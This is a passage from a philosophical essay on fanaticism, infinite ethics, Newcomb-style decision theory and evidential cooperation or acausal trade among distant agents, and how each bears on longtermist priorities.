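DiGiovanni and his co-authors have proposed a way around this called "bracketing". We set aside the consequences we are clueless about and compare the options by the rest. We know that bednets will save children who would have died of malaria, but we have no idea how they will affect the year 3000, so we bracket the year 3000 and buy the nets. With the mugger, we bracket the 3^^^^3 people and keep the five dollars.

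Bracketing tends to favour projects with clear effects in the near future, but it doesn't rule out longtermism, because a donor who is confident that a project makes the far future better has no reason to set the far future aside. However, the answer can depend on whether we divide the consequences by person, by place or by period. An impartial donor may also find it uncomfortable to leave out nearly everyone who will ever live, since those people matter just as much. I think bracketing is the most promising way to refuse the mugger without pretending to know how likely he is to be telling the truth, but its defenders need to explain which divisions are legitimate.

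### Is a partial exit possible?

Cowen and McLaughlin challenge all these attempts to accept some of the arithmetic and reject the rest. They argue that wellbeing must either eventually outweigh everything else or almost stop counting.

Cowen showed how to produce new cases of this kind almost mechanically. His method starts with an obvious choice and keeps adding something tiny to the worse option, such as a life barely worth living or a slightly larger promise from a mugger. McLaughlin also discusses a game from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, in which pressing a button has a 51% chance of doubling all the value in the world and a 49% chance of destroying the world. Each press multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so an expected-value maximiser keeps pressing. After ten presses, the world has only about a 1 in 840 chance of still existing, though if it does, it is 1,024 times as good.

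The argument needs four premises:

- We can compare every pair of options.
- Wellbeing is one of the things that matter.
- More wellbeing never stops counting.
- No other value is infinitely more important than wellbeing.

McLaughlin thinks that some pairs of options can't be compared. On this view, utilitarian reasoning works well in some settings, such as choosing between charities, but no general principle determines which settings those are. Someone who accepts this can fund AI safety for ordinary reasons and still say that the mugger's offer can't be compared with a wallet. But the view gives little guidance on the cases in between, where most of the difficult choices are.

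One commenter suggested giving infinite weight to a rule such as the ban on killing. McLaughlin granted that this avoids the argument but doubted that any plausible rule would help with Hurka's button. A ban on taking any risk with human life would forbid nearly everything.

Other readers defended the methods effective altruists use to weigh moral theories under uncertainty. McLaughlin had claimed that these methods also let the theory with the largest stakes dominate the others. A commenter replied that this is true only of methods that put all theories on a common scale. Under "variance voting", for example, we rescale each theory so that its scores for the available options have the same variance as every other theory's, and no theory gains influence from having larger stakes. However, adding a third option can change how we rank the first two. McLaughlin doubted that the method could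 handle an unlimited set of options.

The argument is right that no exit is free, but it doesn't show that partial exits are impossible. Someone who ignores chances below 1 in 10¹⁶ does accept that further promises from the mugger count for nothing. The same person can still think that a million likely deaths are ten times as bad as 100,000. For them, wellbeing stops counting only when it depends on an extremely unlikely event, which is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up scope sensitivity altogether. (It doesn't save them from Hurka's button if they consider one press at a time, because each press has a 51% chance of success.)

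### What survives

A person's reason for rejecting fanaticism therefore matters more than the rejection itself. In the table, the present-people case is the argument for reducing AI risk for the sake of people alive today. Modest longtermism means spending significantly more on existential risk partly for the sake of future people, and strong longtermism means letting effects on the far future decide the most important choices. Each entry assumes the person accepts the argument's other premises.

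| Reason for rejecting fanaticism | Present-people case | Modest longtermism | Strong longtermism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny probabilities count for nothing | Survives if we judge the group's effect | Survives if a long future on Earth is likely enough | Fails if it depends on futures below the threshold |
| Value has an upper limit | Survives unless the limit is very low | Survives, with smaller stakes | Survives only if the limit is high |
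| Only stochastic dominance can require a long shot | Survives as a permissible choice | Survives as a permissible choice | Borderline as a requirement |
| Bad outcomes deserve extra weight | Survives | Survives, but may favour preventing misery over preventing extinction | Survives, but may reverse the advice about extinction |
| Donors should probably make a difference themselves | Fails for most individual donors | Fails for most individual donors | Fails for most individual donors |
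| Probabilities are imprecise | Survives where the near-term effect is clearly good | Survives only where the long-term effect is clearly good | Fails for most projects if their long-term effects could be good or bad |
| We should bracket effects we are clueless about | Survives where the near-term effect is clearly good | Survives only where the long-term effect is clearly good | Fails where we bracket the far future |
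| Some options are incomparable | Survives | Survives as one consideration among several | Fails as a general rule |

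## What happens if the amount of value is infinite?

The mugger and the devil offered enormous but finite prizes. The next step adds the premise that there is some probability, however small, that the amount of value is infinite. Value could be infinite in two ways, which cause different problems.

The universe might already contain infinitely many people, nearly all of them beyond our reach. Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, gives physical reasons to take this seriously. Satellite measurements are strong evidence that the part of space we can observe has no curvature, and in standard cosmology, space without curvature goes on forever unless it has an unusual shape. A second reason comes from inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. In many versions, this expansion always continues somewhere and produces infinitely many "pocket universes"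 where life could arise. The physicist Sean Carroll calls the question open.

The other possibility is that something we do could create infinite value. That requires much more speculative physics, because the speed of light and the fact that the universe will eventually run down seem to limit us to finite effects. *Longtermism in an Infinite World* (Tarsney and Wilkinson, 2023) mentions some ways around the limit. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or build computers that complete infinitely many calculations in a finite time, though neither idea is established physics.

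### Adding to an infinite total

Suppose there are infinitely many people, each with a wellbeing of 1, and we can add 10⁵⁰ good lives:

- Do nothing: 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.
- Add the lives: ∞ + 10⁵⁰ = ∞.

If total wellbeing is already infinite, adding more happy lives doesn't change it, so someone who ranks outcomes by total wellbeing has no reason to add those lives, or to save them if they already exist. They have no reason to object to a genocide either, since ∞ − 10⁵⁰ is still ∞. In his 2011 paper *Infinite Ethics*, Bostrom called this "infinitarian paralysis" and thought that any theory that adds up value must solve it or be abandoned.

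If there is also infinite misery, there may be no total. Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics* (2022) describes a world with infinitely many happy people at +2 and infinitely many unhappy people at −1. The running total for these same people depends on the order in which we count them. If we count one unhappy person for each happy one, it grows without limit. If we count two, it cycles through 2, 1, 0 and never settles. If we count three, it falls without limit.

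### Any chance of heaven

In Pascal's original wager, even a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance that God rewards believers with eternal happiness gives belief an infinite expected value:

- Certainly save 10⁵⁰ lives: 10⁵⁰.
- A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of heaven: 10⁻¹⁰⁰ × ∞ = ∞.

A low enough probability or a high enough price would make the mugger's offer a bad one, but these details don't matter when the payoff is infinite. Carlsmith points out that someone who reasons this way will accept any finite loss for any chance of an infinite payoff, even if the payoff is only a single barely conscious lizard that is slightly happy forever.

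The calculation doesn't favor believing in God over atheism, though. An atheist might convert later, so atheism also has some chance of leading to heaven, and its expected value is infinite too. The same is true of tossing a coin to decide whether to believe. To rank these options, we have to compare the probabilities directly, so that a 51% chance of heaven is better than a 50% chance. But then even the smallest difference in the chance of an infinite payoff outweighs everything finite.

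People who refuse the mugger by ignoring tiny probabilities can refuse Pascal's wager in the same way. This doesn't solve the paralysis, because an infinite universe isn't very unlikely. Putting an upper limit on value can make the paralysis worse. If infinitely many happy people have already brought the universe to the limit, saving another life adds nothing. To avoid this, the limit would have to apply to the value of what we change, not to the value of everything that exists.

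### Two principles that conflict

Perhaps we can compare infinite worlds without using totals. Carlsmith starts with two principles that seem hard to deny:

- **Pareto:** if two worlds contain the same people, and one is better for some of them and worse for none, it is the better world. (Carlsmith uses a weaker version, in which infinitely many people must benefit.)
- **Neutrality:** rearranging who has which level of wellbeing makes a world neither better nor worse.

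Now imagine an endless row of people, each one unit happier than the neighbour on their left, and that we can make everyone one unit happier.

| | … | Ann | Ben | Cat | Dan | Eve | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
| After | … | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |

Pareto implies that the second world is better, because everyone in it is better off. But each world has exactly one person at every whole-number level of wellbeing, positive and negative. We could turn the first world into the second just by giving each person the wellbeing of the neighbour on their right, so neutrality implies that the worlds are equally good. This conflict can't arise with five people, because raising levels 1 to 5 by one gives 2 to 6, a different set of numbers.

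According to Carlsmith, most philosophers who work on this give up neutrality, since it seems terrible to be indifferent to helping infinitely many people with no downside. But he finds neutrality hard to give up. A third world could contain complete strangers, again with one person at every whole number. It looks exactly as good as the first world, and also exactly as good as the second, because it shouldn't matter who the people are. But if the second world is better than the first, the third can't be exactly as good as both.

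### Counting only the difference we make

The simplest repair for paralysis is to stop asking how much value there is and ask how much an action adds. Tarsney and Wilkinson call one version Sum of Differences. We subtract each person's wellbeing in one outcome from their wellbeing in the other, and add up the results:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
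| Outcome B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| A minus B | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … |

Both totals are infinite, but the differences add up to 1, so A is better. By the same method, 10⁵⁰ extra good lives once again have the value of 10⁵⁰ good lives. *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018), a Marginal Revolution blog post on Askell's thesis, gives an everyday example: someone who receives chocolate ice cream seems better off, and we shouldn't have to study the rest of the cosmos to judge that.

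Tarsney and Wilkinson extend the method to uncertain outcomes. Anyone whose chances are the same whichever option we choose drops out of the comparison. For example, on some versions of current cosmology, random fluctuations will go on producing conscious brains forever after all ordinary life has ended. What we do today may change which brains appear, but we have no idea how, so the probabilities are the same for every option and we can ignore them.

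Nearly every serious proposal for comparing infinite worlds gives the same verdict as Sum of Differences in the cases Sum of Differences covers. So if our predictable effects are finite, we can reason as if the part of the universe we affect were the only part, and the usual case for longtermism is unchanged.

The method gives no answer when a choice creates infinitely many gains and infinitely many losses. Suppose we could influence whether an infinite future society is equal or unequal. Wellbeing alternates between 2 and 6 in the unequal society and between 3 and 4 in the equal one. Subtracting the equal society's values from the unequal society's gives −1, +2, −1, +2 and so on. If we add these differences in that order, the unequal society comes out ahead by an ever larger amount. If we count three losses before each gain, the equal society comes out ahead.

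Choosing breakfast probably doesn't involve anything like this. But preventing extinction makes it more likely that our descendants will create new universes, with infinitely many good lives and perhaps infinitely many bad ones. So the method is most likely to fail for the choices longtermists care about most.

There is another problem, even when each possible outcome changes only two lives. Imagine that somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads, with these effects on an infinite row of people:

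| First heads | Probability | Who gains | Who loses | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | Person 1 gains 1 | Person 2 loses 2 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | 1/4 | Person 2 gains 5 | Person 3 loses 6 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | 1/8 | Person 3 gains 13 | Person 4 loses 14 | −1 |
| … | … | … | … | −1 |

Whatever happens, the losses exceed the gains by 1, so playing seems worse than not playing. Yet the game is a good bet for every person. Person 2, for example, has an expected gain of (1/4 × 5) − (1/2 × 2) = 0.25, and the pattern continues down the row. *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation* (Hong and Russell, 2024) shows that this kind of conflict between what is better for everyone and what is sure to turn out better arises for many theories besides utilitarianism, and for many ways of handling risk besides expected value.

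### Adding up expanding regions

To compare infinite gains with infinite losses, we need an order to add them in. People have no natural order, since we could list them by height or by age, but places do. The philosophers Peter Vallentyne and Shelly Kagan proposed starting at one point and expanding a region at the same speed in every direction. One world is better than another if, wherever we start, the wellbeing inside the region eventually stays higher in that world by more than some fixed amount. This approach, called expansionism, gives the right answer for the row of people who each gain one unit, at least if they all stay where they are.

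It also makes distance matter in a bizarre way. Carlsmith imagines an infinite line of happy planets that will never have any contact. Suppose they are 1,000 light-years apart and we can pull them slightly closer, to 999, without anyone on them noticing. A region that reaches a billion light-years in each direction then contains about 2,000 extra happy planets, and one reaching a trillion contains about 2 million. The gain grows without limit as the region expands, so it eventually outweighs any finite number of hellish planets we might create in the process.

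Askell rejects expansionism because it conflicts with Pareto. In one of her examples, infinitely many people live on an infinite chain of islands. In the "Balmy" world, three out of four people on the islands are happy, and in the "Blustery" world, only one in four is. Expansionism ranks Balmy higher. But the two worlds contain the same people living in different places, and we can arrange them so that some are happier in Blustery and none are worse off. If we cared about those people, it seems we would choose Blustery.

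Time causes a similar conflict. In one example, Alice lives in a room, then Bob, then Cindy, and so on forever. Each of them could have either 100 happy years or 1,000 slightly less happy years. The longer lives are better overall for every person but worse at every moment. Carlsmith would choose the longer lives, because people matter to him more than moments do.

He still thinks expansionism is probably the best current theory. Accepting it would be awkward for longtermists, because their argument depends on the idea that it doesn't matter when or where a person lives. Someone who lets location matter for planets has a harder time treating location as obviously irrelevant, even though it wouldn't follow that people far from us count for less.

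Other repairs use a different kind of number for the total or weight people differently. Bostrom explored hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities of different sizes, but the results depend on an arbitrary technical choice. Carlsmith gives the example of a world where people's levels of wellbeing are 2, 2, −2, 2, −2 and so on. Depending on that choice, this world is either twice or four times as good as a world with one person at 1. Another repair gives people smaller and smaller weights so that the total stays finite. If the first person gets a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, the first person's happiness makes up for equal misery in everyone else.

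### Accepting that some worlds can't be compared

Askell keeps Pareto and concludes that most pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable, meaning that neither is at least as good as the other. Besides Pareto, her argument uses transitivity and two principles about identity, which together imply that a comparison still holds if people swap places in both worlds. A simple version needs three infinitely large groups of people and four worlds:

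| | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Happy | Sad | Sad |
| World 2 | Sad | Happy | Happy |
| World 3 (World 1 with A and B swapped) | Sad | Happy | Sad |
| World 4 (World 2 with A and B swapped) | Happy | Sad | Happy |

Suppose World 1 is at least as good as World 2. Then World 3 is at least as good as World 4, because the second pair differs from the first only in which people are in which position. By Pareto, World 2 is better than World 3, since group C is happier in World 2 and nobody is worse off. For the same reason, World 4 is better than World 1. So World 1 is at least as good as World 2, which is better than World 3, which is at least as good as World 4, which is better than World 1. This means World 1 is better than itself, which is impossible.

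World 2 can't be at least as good as World 1 either. Group A is infinite, so we can split it into two infinite halves, swap one half with everyone in B and C, and repeat the argument. When every group is infinite and we ignore where people live, it means nothing that two of the three groups in World 2 are happy, although this makes World 2 look better in the table.

Askell argues that giving up any of her principles would have serious drawbacks, but she also thinks that widespread incomparability causes serious trouble for theories of what we are permitted to do. For example, a person can lose money by making permissible trades. Someone about to create the "before" world in the earlier example would gladly pay a dollar to create the "after" world instead. They are then permitted to swap that for the world of strangers, and the world of strangers for the original world, because the worlds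 in each swap are incomparable. They end up with the world they started with and one dollar less. They could avoid this by remembering their earlier choices and refusing the last swap, but they would then be treating two incomparable worlds as if one were worse.

Tarsney and Wilkinson think some incomparability is probably unavoidable. Any ranking of infinite worlds that satisfies a weak form of Pareto, and is neutral when finitely many people swap places, must either leave some pairs of worlds unranked or be impossible to write down explicitly. But if nearly every choice that affects the long-term future were between incomparable outcomes, Tarsney and Wilkinson would take that as a good reason to reject the total view rather than conclude that nothing we do makes the world better.

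### Does this step break the method?

The earlier steps led to strange recommendations, such as putting most resources into preventing extinction. Carlsmith thinks infinite worlds pose a worse problem, because a utilitarian who is proud of accepting whatever the calculation recommends no longer gets a recommendation. In his words, "the bullet-biting utilitarian train runs out of track". Even someone who decides to care only about infinite value doesn't know which infinite outcome to choose.

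Carlsmith tests this with the most hard-headed view he can construct. It ranks worlds with infinite pleasure and finite pain at the top, worlds with infinite pain and finite pleasure at the bottom, and treats all worlds with infinite amounts of both as equal. It therefore ranks a heaven where each of infinitely many people once gets a speck in their eye equal to a hell where each once gets to lick a lollipop, since both contain infinite pleasure and infinite pain. The view would also trade the heaven for a near-certainty of the hell if the trade came with a tiny chance of getting the happy lizard instead. Carlsmith adds that this isn't even faithful to the utilitarian idea, since a few seconds of heaven could easily make up for each speck.

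He is right about choices like these, but they don't show that adding up value fails everywhere. When an action affects finitely many people, the differences it makes add up to the same total in any order. A principled rule is therefore to trust the sum when the order of counting can't change it. This lets a donor compare bednets with vaccines in an infinite universe without first finding a theory that ranks that heaven above that hell. The rule doesn't solve fanaticism, because adding up value still has the strange implication that we should sacrifice anything finite for a slightly better chance of an infinite payoff. Rejecting that implication requires one of the responses to the mugger, all of which have drawbacks.

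Rejecting utilitarianism doesn't remove the problem. Wilkinson notes that many non-utilitarians think we should save five strangers rather than one when no promises, rights or special relationships are involved, because saving five does more good. If the world is already infinite, ordinary addition can't show that it does. Someone who thinks morality is only about keeping promises and respecting rights could avoid most of this problem, but hardly anyone thinks the number of people we save never matters. Carlsmith adds that even someone who judges actions by character must still prefer the heaven with specks to the hell with lollipops.

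### Who stops here, and what remains of longtermism

Some people stop because they don't think infinite quantities belong in decisions. On the Effective Altruism Forum version of *On infinite ethics*, a commenter called djbinder argued that infinities make sense only as the limits of finite processes. Another commenter illustrated this with numbered tennis balls. Someone throws one into a room every second, and someone else throws one out every two seconds. We can't say how many are left after infinite time until we specify how the second person picks them. If the even-numbered balls go out, infinitely many are left, but if the balls go out in the order they came in, none are.

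This explains many of the paradoxes, and djbinder accepted that it means giving up full neutrality. Carlsmith replied that fixing an order doesn't remove the strangeness, because two worlds that differ only in how we arrange the same levels of wellbeing still seem equally good. It is also unclear how the approach applies to space, which may be infinite without any process that makes it so.

David Manheim, co-author of a paper arguing that the value at stake in our decisions is finite, objected in a comment on the essay that the subject takes up too much effort and has little relevance to real choices. He argued that even if the universe is infinite, physics strongly favours the view that the part we can affect is finite. Carlsmith agreed that this is probably so, but thought the remaining chance was enough to matter. Manheim answered that people with limited time need more than a non-zero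 possibility before they take up an idea, and that new discoveries in physics have mostly tightened the limits on what we can do. That is a good reason not to reorganise one's life around new universes, but a weaker reason to assume that everything is finite. As Bostrom pointed out, someone who assumed this would have to keep insisting that the universe is finite however strong the evidence against it.

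Tarsney and Wilkinson think finite priorities will probably survive, though they call their results "mixed and uncertain". If we can predictably affect only finitely many people, the total view supports longtermism as before. If we can affect infinitely many and can compare the results, the case becomes stronger, since the infinite effects would almost all be in the far future. It fails only if the results are incomparable. They consider four ways to avoid the problem by abandoning the total view, all of which make the case for longtermism weaker: discounting future wellbeing, giving up impartial value, counting only people who will exist whatever we choose, and ignoring small probabilities. They find each less plausible than living with an unfinished theory. (Discounting by date doesn't even help if there are infinitely many people alive at once.)

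Carlsmith also ends up close to familiar longtermist priorities, but for a different reason. He thinks the best response to infinite ethics today is to help humanity survive until it is much wiser, and let our successors decide what to do. He would be nervous about anyone who left a job in preventing pandemics, or converted to Catholicism, because of an argument about infinity. The advice is sensible, but it relies on our descendants being wise enough to find the answer and good enough to act on it.

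Carlsmith expects those descendants might not want to fill space with as many happy minds as possible, because using more galaxies may not make an infinite project more valuable. He finds one way of doing infinite good, which requires no new physics, more plausible than creating new universes. If the universe is infinite, infinitely many people may face choices very like ours, and our decisions may be evidence of theirs.

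## Can we cooperate with beings we will never meet?

The universe only has to be very large, not infinite, to contain distant people who reason about their choices much as we do. Their existence affects what we should do only if we add a premise from decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The premise is that a choice can be worth making because it is evidence of a good outcome, even though it doesn't cause that outcome. Some people who accept this premise think we should partly pursue the goals of agents we can never reach, because doing so would be evidence that those agents are partly pursuing ours.

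### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. You face two boxes. A transparent one contains $1,000, and an opaque one contains either $1 million or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is almost always right has already put $1 million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both.

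Three theories give reasons for different answers:

- Causal decision theory: choose the act that will cause the best results in expectation. The contents are already fixed, and taking both boxes always gets you $1,000 more, so take both.
- Evidential decision theory: choose the act that you would be happiest to learn you had chosen. Taking one box is strong evidence that it contains $1 million, so take one.
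- Functional decision theory: choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere that something runs or accurately models it. The predictor modelled your procedure, so take one.

Evidential and functional theory disagree when you already know the outcome that your choice would otherwise be evidence about. In a case that Carlsmith described to Wiblin and colleagues, you are dying of thirst in the desert. A selfish driver who predicts extremely well will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him $10,000 there. Once you reach the city, you are safe whether you pay or not. A follower of causal or evidential theory would therefore keep the money, so the driver leaves them in the desert. Functional theory recommends paying, and Carlsmith finds it very plausible that paying is right.

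A common objection to evidential theory involves a gene that causes deadly throat abscesses and also makes people want to chew gum. Chewing gum gives some protection. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among people without it, 8% of chewers die, compared with 11% of non-chewers. So everyone should chew. But wanting gum is a sign of the gene, and evidential theory seems to recommend avoiding gum just to avoid evidence of having the gene.

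In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld replies that someone who studies these figures to decide whether to chew gum learns little about their genes from the decision, because the gene probably works through a craving and not through reasoning about statistics. He also thinks a link created by a gene differs from the link between two agents who reason alike. Because of this difference, functional decision theory recommends both chewing the gum and taking one box.

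### The twin case

Carlsmith finds another case more convincing than Newcomb's problem. In it, you are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. An exact copy of you is light-years away and receives the same inputs. Each of you can keep $1,000 or send the other $1 million.

| | Twin sends | Twin keeps |
|---|---|---|
| You send | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You keep | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

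If the twin chooses as you do with probability p, evidential reasoning gives these expected amounts:

- Send: p × $1,000,000.
- Keep: $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000.

Sending is better when p is above 0.5005. The link can therefore be far from perfect. At p = 0.6, sending is worth $600,000 and keeping is worth $401,000. (Newcomb's problem has the same threshold if p is the predictor's accuracy.)

A causal theorist would object that the twin's choice doesn't depend on yours. If q is the probability that the twin sends the money, sending gets you q × $1,000,000, and keeping gets you $1,000 more, whatever q is. Carlsmith thinks it's a mistake to use the same q in both calculations. If you write a message on your whiteboard, your twin will write the same message on theirs, so you can decide what their whiteboard will say. He calls this a weird form of control and thinks we should count it when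 deciding what to do.

The causal theorist can grant that sending is good news about the twin and still deny that good news is a reason to act. In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box end up richer, but on this view that is because the predictor rewards irrationality. Causal theorists accept that, before the prediction, it would be rational to turn yourself into someone who takes one box. This implies that people who follow the theory should stop using it, which is uncomfortable for a theory of rational choice but not contradictory.

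Causal theory has more supporters among philosophers. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, cites as evidence a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers published in 2014. Carlsmith said in 2023 that his view was probably still in the minority in academic philosophy but more popular in the San Francisco Bay Area, partly because of work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

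### From one twin to a large universe

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the word "superrationality" for cooperating because similar reasoners will probably do the same. In a version of his game that Oesterheld describes, 20 people who think alike each choose in private whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating earns each of the other 19 players $2, while defecting earns the defector $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects.

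Suppose your cooperating is evidence that the others will too, and raises your estimate of each one's chance of cooperating by d. You then expect an extra 19 × $2 × d, or $38d, at a cost of $5, so cooperating pays if d is above about 13%. With a billion other players, it pays if d is above 1 in 400 million. This is why the size of the universe seems to matter so much.

Oesterheld applied the idea to the whole universe in 2017. Imagine someone who only wants to reduce suffering and lives where little suffering remains. They can reduce it slightly more, which is worth 1 unit to them, or create a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value such things. Far away, someone who cares only about art lives in a world with plenty of art and a lot of suffering that would be easy to relieve. If they reason alike, each one's decision to help the other's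 cause is evidence that the other will do the same. If both help, both do better than if each had pursued only their own aim.

In his simplest model, there are n agents whose choices match perfectly. Each can produce a benefit of size b for its own values, or a benefit of size B for each of k agents chosen at random. If you help others, so does everyone else, and your expected benefit is:

n × (k/n) × B = kB.

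Helping others is therefore better whenever kB is larger than b. The agents you help don't have to be the ones who can help you, and it doesn't matter how many others benefit without cooperating.

The conclusion needs several premises besides the one about evidence. There must be many distant agents whose choices are correlated with ours, and some of them must have different values from us, or there would be nothing to trade. We and they must each care about what happens in the other's part of the universe. We must also have some idea of what they want and be able to provide it with fewer resources than we would need to advance our own aims.

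The last condition can fail even between perfectly rational agents. Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each with 100 tons of steel in a separate universe. Any steel the queen turns into staples can't become paperclips, so neither gains by compromising. He thinks such cases are rare, because most resources serve some goals better than others and many goals are compatible, as when a society is both happy and virtuous.

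### Weak links and unknown values

Real aliens are not exact copies of us, so our choices may be very weak evidence of theirs. Oesterheld replies that there are enough aliens to make up for this. Even if our choices are evidence about only 0.01% of agents, that might still be a billion agents. If our cooperating makes each of them one percentage point more likely to cooperate, we should expect 10 million more to do so.

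Some agents might instead tend to do the opposite of what we do. Oesterheld doubts that this is common, because learning that one randomly chosen agent cooperates should make us think cooperation is more widespread. A group can also contain only so much opposition, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A always does the same as C.

These replies don't settle whether we resemble the right agents. This matters because our compromising is also evidence that distant agents who share our values will compromise, and our values lose something each time they do (Treutlein, 2023, *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*). A larger universe therefore increases both the gains and the losses.

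Suppose 25% of the agents whose choices go with ours have different values and 75% share ours. Each compromise costs the agent's own values 1 unit and gives the other side's values 4:

- Gain from the others' compromises: 0.25 × 4 = 1.
- Loss from compromises by agents like us: 0.75 × 1 = 0.75.

Compromise is worthwhile here, but if each compromise gave the other side only 2 units, the gain would be 0.5 and we should refuse. Adding more agents in the same proportions wouldn't change that. The objection about weak links is therefore strongest if the agents who reason most like us also tend to want what we want. Oesterheld thinks agents with all kinds of values could use the same decision theory. That is plausible, but we can't infer from it how many do.

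Treutlein also calculates how much two groups with different values gain when each divides its resources between both sets of values. The gain depends on how likely each agent thinks it is that another agent shares its values, and on how quickly extra resources become less useful. In the table, gains are a percentage of what agents could expect if everyone pursued only their own values. The last column assumes that each agent has a billion units of resources.

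| Chance that another agent shares one's values | Gain if value grows with the square root of resources | Gain if value grows with the logarithm of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 75% | 5% | 30% |
| 90% | 0.6% | 9% |

If the value an agent gets from resources grows with their square root, the gains from cooperation shrink very quickly, because each side expects fewer partners and also gives less to the other. If value grows with the logarithm, each further unit of resources soon adds so little by the agent's own values that sharing remains worthwhile for longer. Nobody knows which curve better describes the values of distant civilisations, if either does.

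We also don't know what those values are. Oesterheld suggests using evolutionary psychology and the study of how cultures develop to make educated guesses. He points out that we don't have to identify any particular species. If many agents have roughly similar values, and we try to help one group but get its values slightly wrong, we will probably help another. But their values might instead form small, widely separated clusters, in which case a slightly wrong guess would help nobody. Some agents are also almost impossible to help, such as a civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who value only new and interesting theorems and can prove any theorem that we could.

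### Agreeing without talking

Even if everybody wants to compromise, they have to settle on the same compromise without discussing it. Oesterheld and Treutlein agree that to get the full benefit, all cooperators have to promote the same weighted mix of everyone's values. But cooperators can choose the weights in many ways, and one who chooses differently from the rest wastes part of the benefit.

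Treutlein suggests that agents might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, a rule from economics that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. The rule rests on a few plausible principles, so distant agents might discover it too. But some agents can still have a reason to exclude others. In one of his examples, three agents would get 3 units each by acting alone. Under the rule, two of them get 4.33 each and the third gets 5.67, because the third is easy to help but can do little in return. The first two could get 5 each by cooperating only with each other.

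Treutlein also shows that mutual cooperation can be stable, meaning that each agent's choice is the best one given what that choice indicates about the others. But the outcome where everyone pursues their own values is also stable, as are many different compromises. The mathematics therefore supports the claim that distant cooperation is coherent, but it can't establish that distant agents actually cooperate, or on what terms. That depends on what our choices are evidence of, which Treutlein leaves open.

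### Acausal trade and threats

"Acausal trade" often means any cooperation without causal contact, but in a narrower sense it requires agents to predict or simulate one another. Suppose two superintelligent AIs in separate universes can each work out how the other thinks. Each might promote some of the other's goals only if its simulation shows the other doing the same. Oesterheld's proposal, now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds, relies on agents reasoning similarly rather than simulating one another. Treutlein thinks humans might be capable of this, but that acausal trade in the narrow sense probably requires superhuman AI.

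But he doesn't think a principled boundary separates the two. To work out what our choice tells us about a distant agent, we have to consider how that agent would reason about agents like us, while it tries to do the same. So we can't finish predicting it before we start deciding. Max Daniel, who commented on a draft, wrote that this was connected to some of his reasons for doubting that evidential cooperation has practical implications for humans.

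Simulation also makes threats possible. An AI could work out whether we would give in if it committed itself to doing something we would hate, such as creating minds that suffer. It would have a reason to make that commitment if we would give in, but would gain nothing from it if we would refuse whatever it did. People can't simulate such an AI, so they can't know what it has threatened, and anyone who tries to guess its demands and obey them is in effect giving in to a threat they have imagined.

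Treutlein thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to coercion, and that threats probably matter even less in evidential cooperation, where nobody explicitly makes them. His model still has to assume what each side would do without a compromise. If it assumes they would carry out threats, the bargaining rule can leave an agent worse off than if everyone had pursued their own values. Refusing to give in seems right, but it is sometimes hard to tell a threat from an offer when nobody has agreed on what would happen otherwise.

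### The evidentialist's wager

A person who accepts every earlier step can still stop here if they accept causal decision theory. "The Evidentialist's Wager" argues that even they should usually act as evidential decision theory recommends, if they are altruistic and not certain that causal decision theory is right.

MacAskill and colleagues (2021) start with a version of Newcomb's problem about saving lives. Box A contains one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B contains ten doses if a predictor expected you to take only B, and is otherwise empty. If the predictor is never wrong, taking only B saves nine more lives according to evidential theory, while taking both saves one more according to causal theory. Someone who weights each theory's stakes by its probability of being true should take only B if they give evidential theory more than a 10% chance.

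Now suppose a billion distant people face the same choice, and your taking only B makes each of them 1% more likely to do so:

- Evidential theory: 1,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 9 = 90 million more lives in favour of taking only B.
- Causal theory: still one life in favour of taking both.

The required probability falls from 10% to about 1 in 90 million. If the universe contains infinitely many such people, the argument also needs a way to compare infinite worlds.

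The wager assumes that we should hedge when we are unsure which decision theory is right. To support this, MacAskill and colleagues imagine that the transparent box contains a stick of gum, while the opaque one may contain a million doses of the cure. Risking the cure for gum seems reckless, even for someone who thinks causal theory is probably right. If the transparent box instead contains a million doses and only the gum depends on the prediction, taking both boxes seems better. In an experiment, people were more likely to take only one box when more was at stake according to evidential theory.

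They also imagine a book from the year 10,000 that reveals the correct decision theory. Paying $5 to read it before deciding about the cure seems sensible. But according to each theory on its own, we should make the choice it favours and save the $5, so the purchase makes sense only if our uncertainty about the theories matters.

These cases are good evidence that we should hedge when both theories are reasonably likely, and MacAskill and colleagues state their principle for cases where the probabilities aren't very different. The cases don't show that a 1 in 90 million chance should determine what we do. Multiplying the number of distant people by a thousand makes the required probability about a thousand times smaller, just as the mugger can make up for any doubt by promising more. Someone who refuses the mugger by ignoring tiny probabilities, or by not letting the moral theory with the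 largest stakes override the others, can do the same here.

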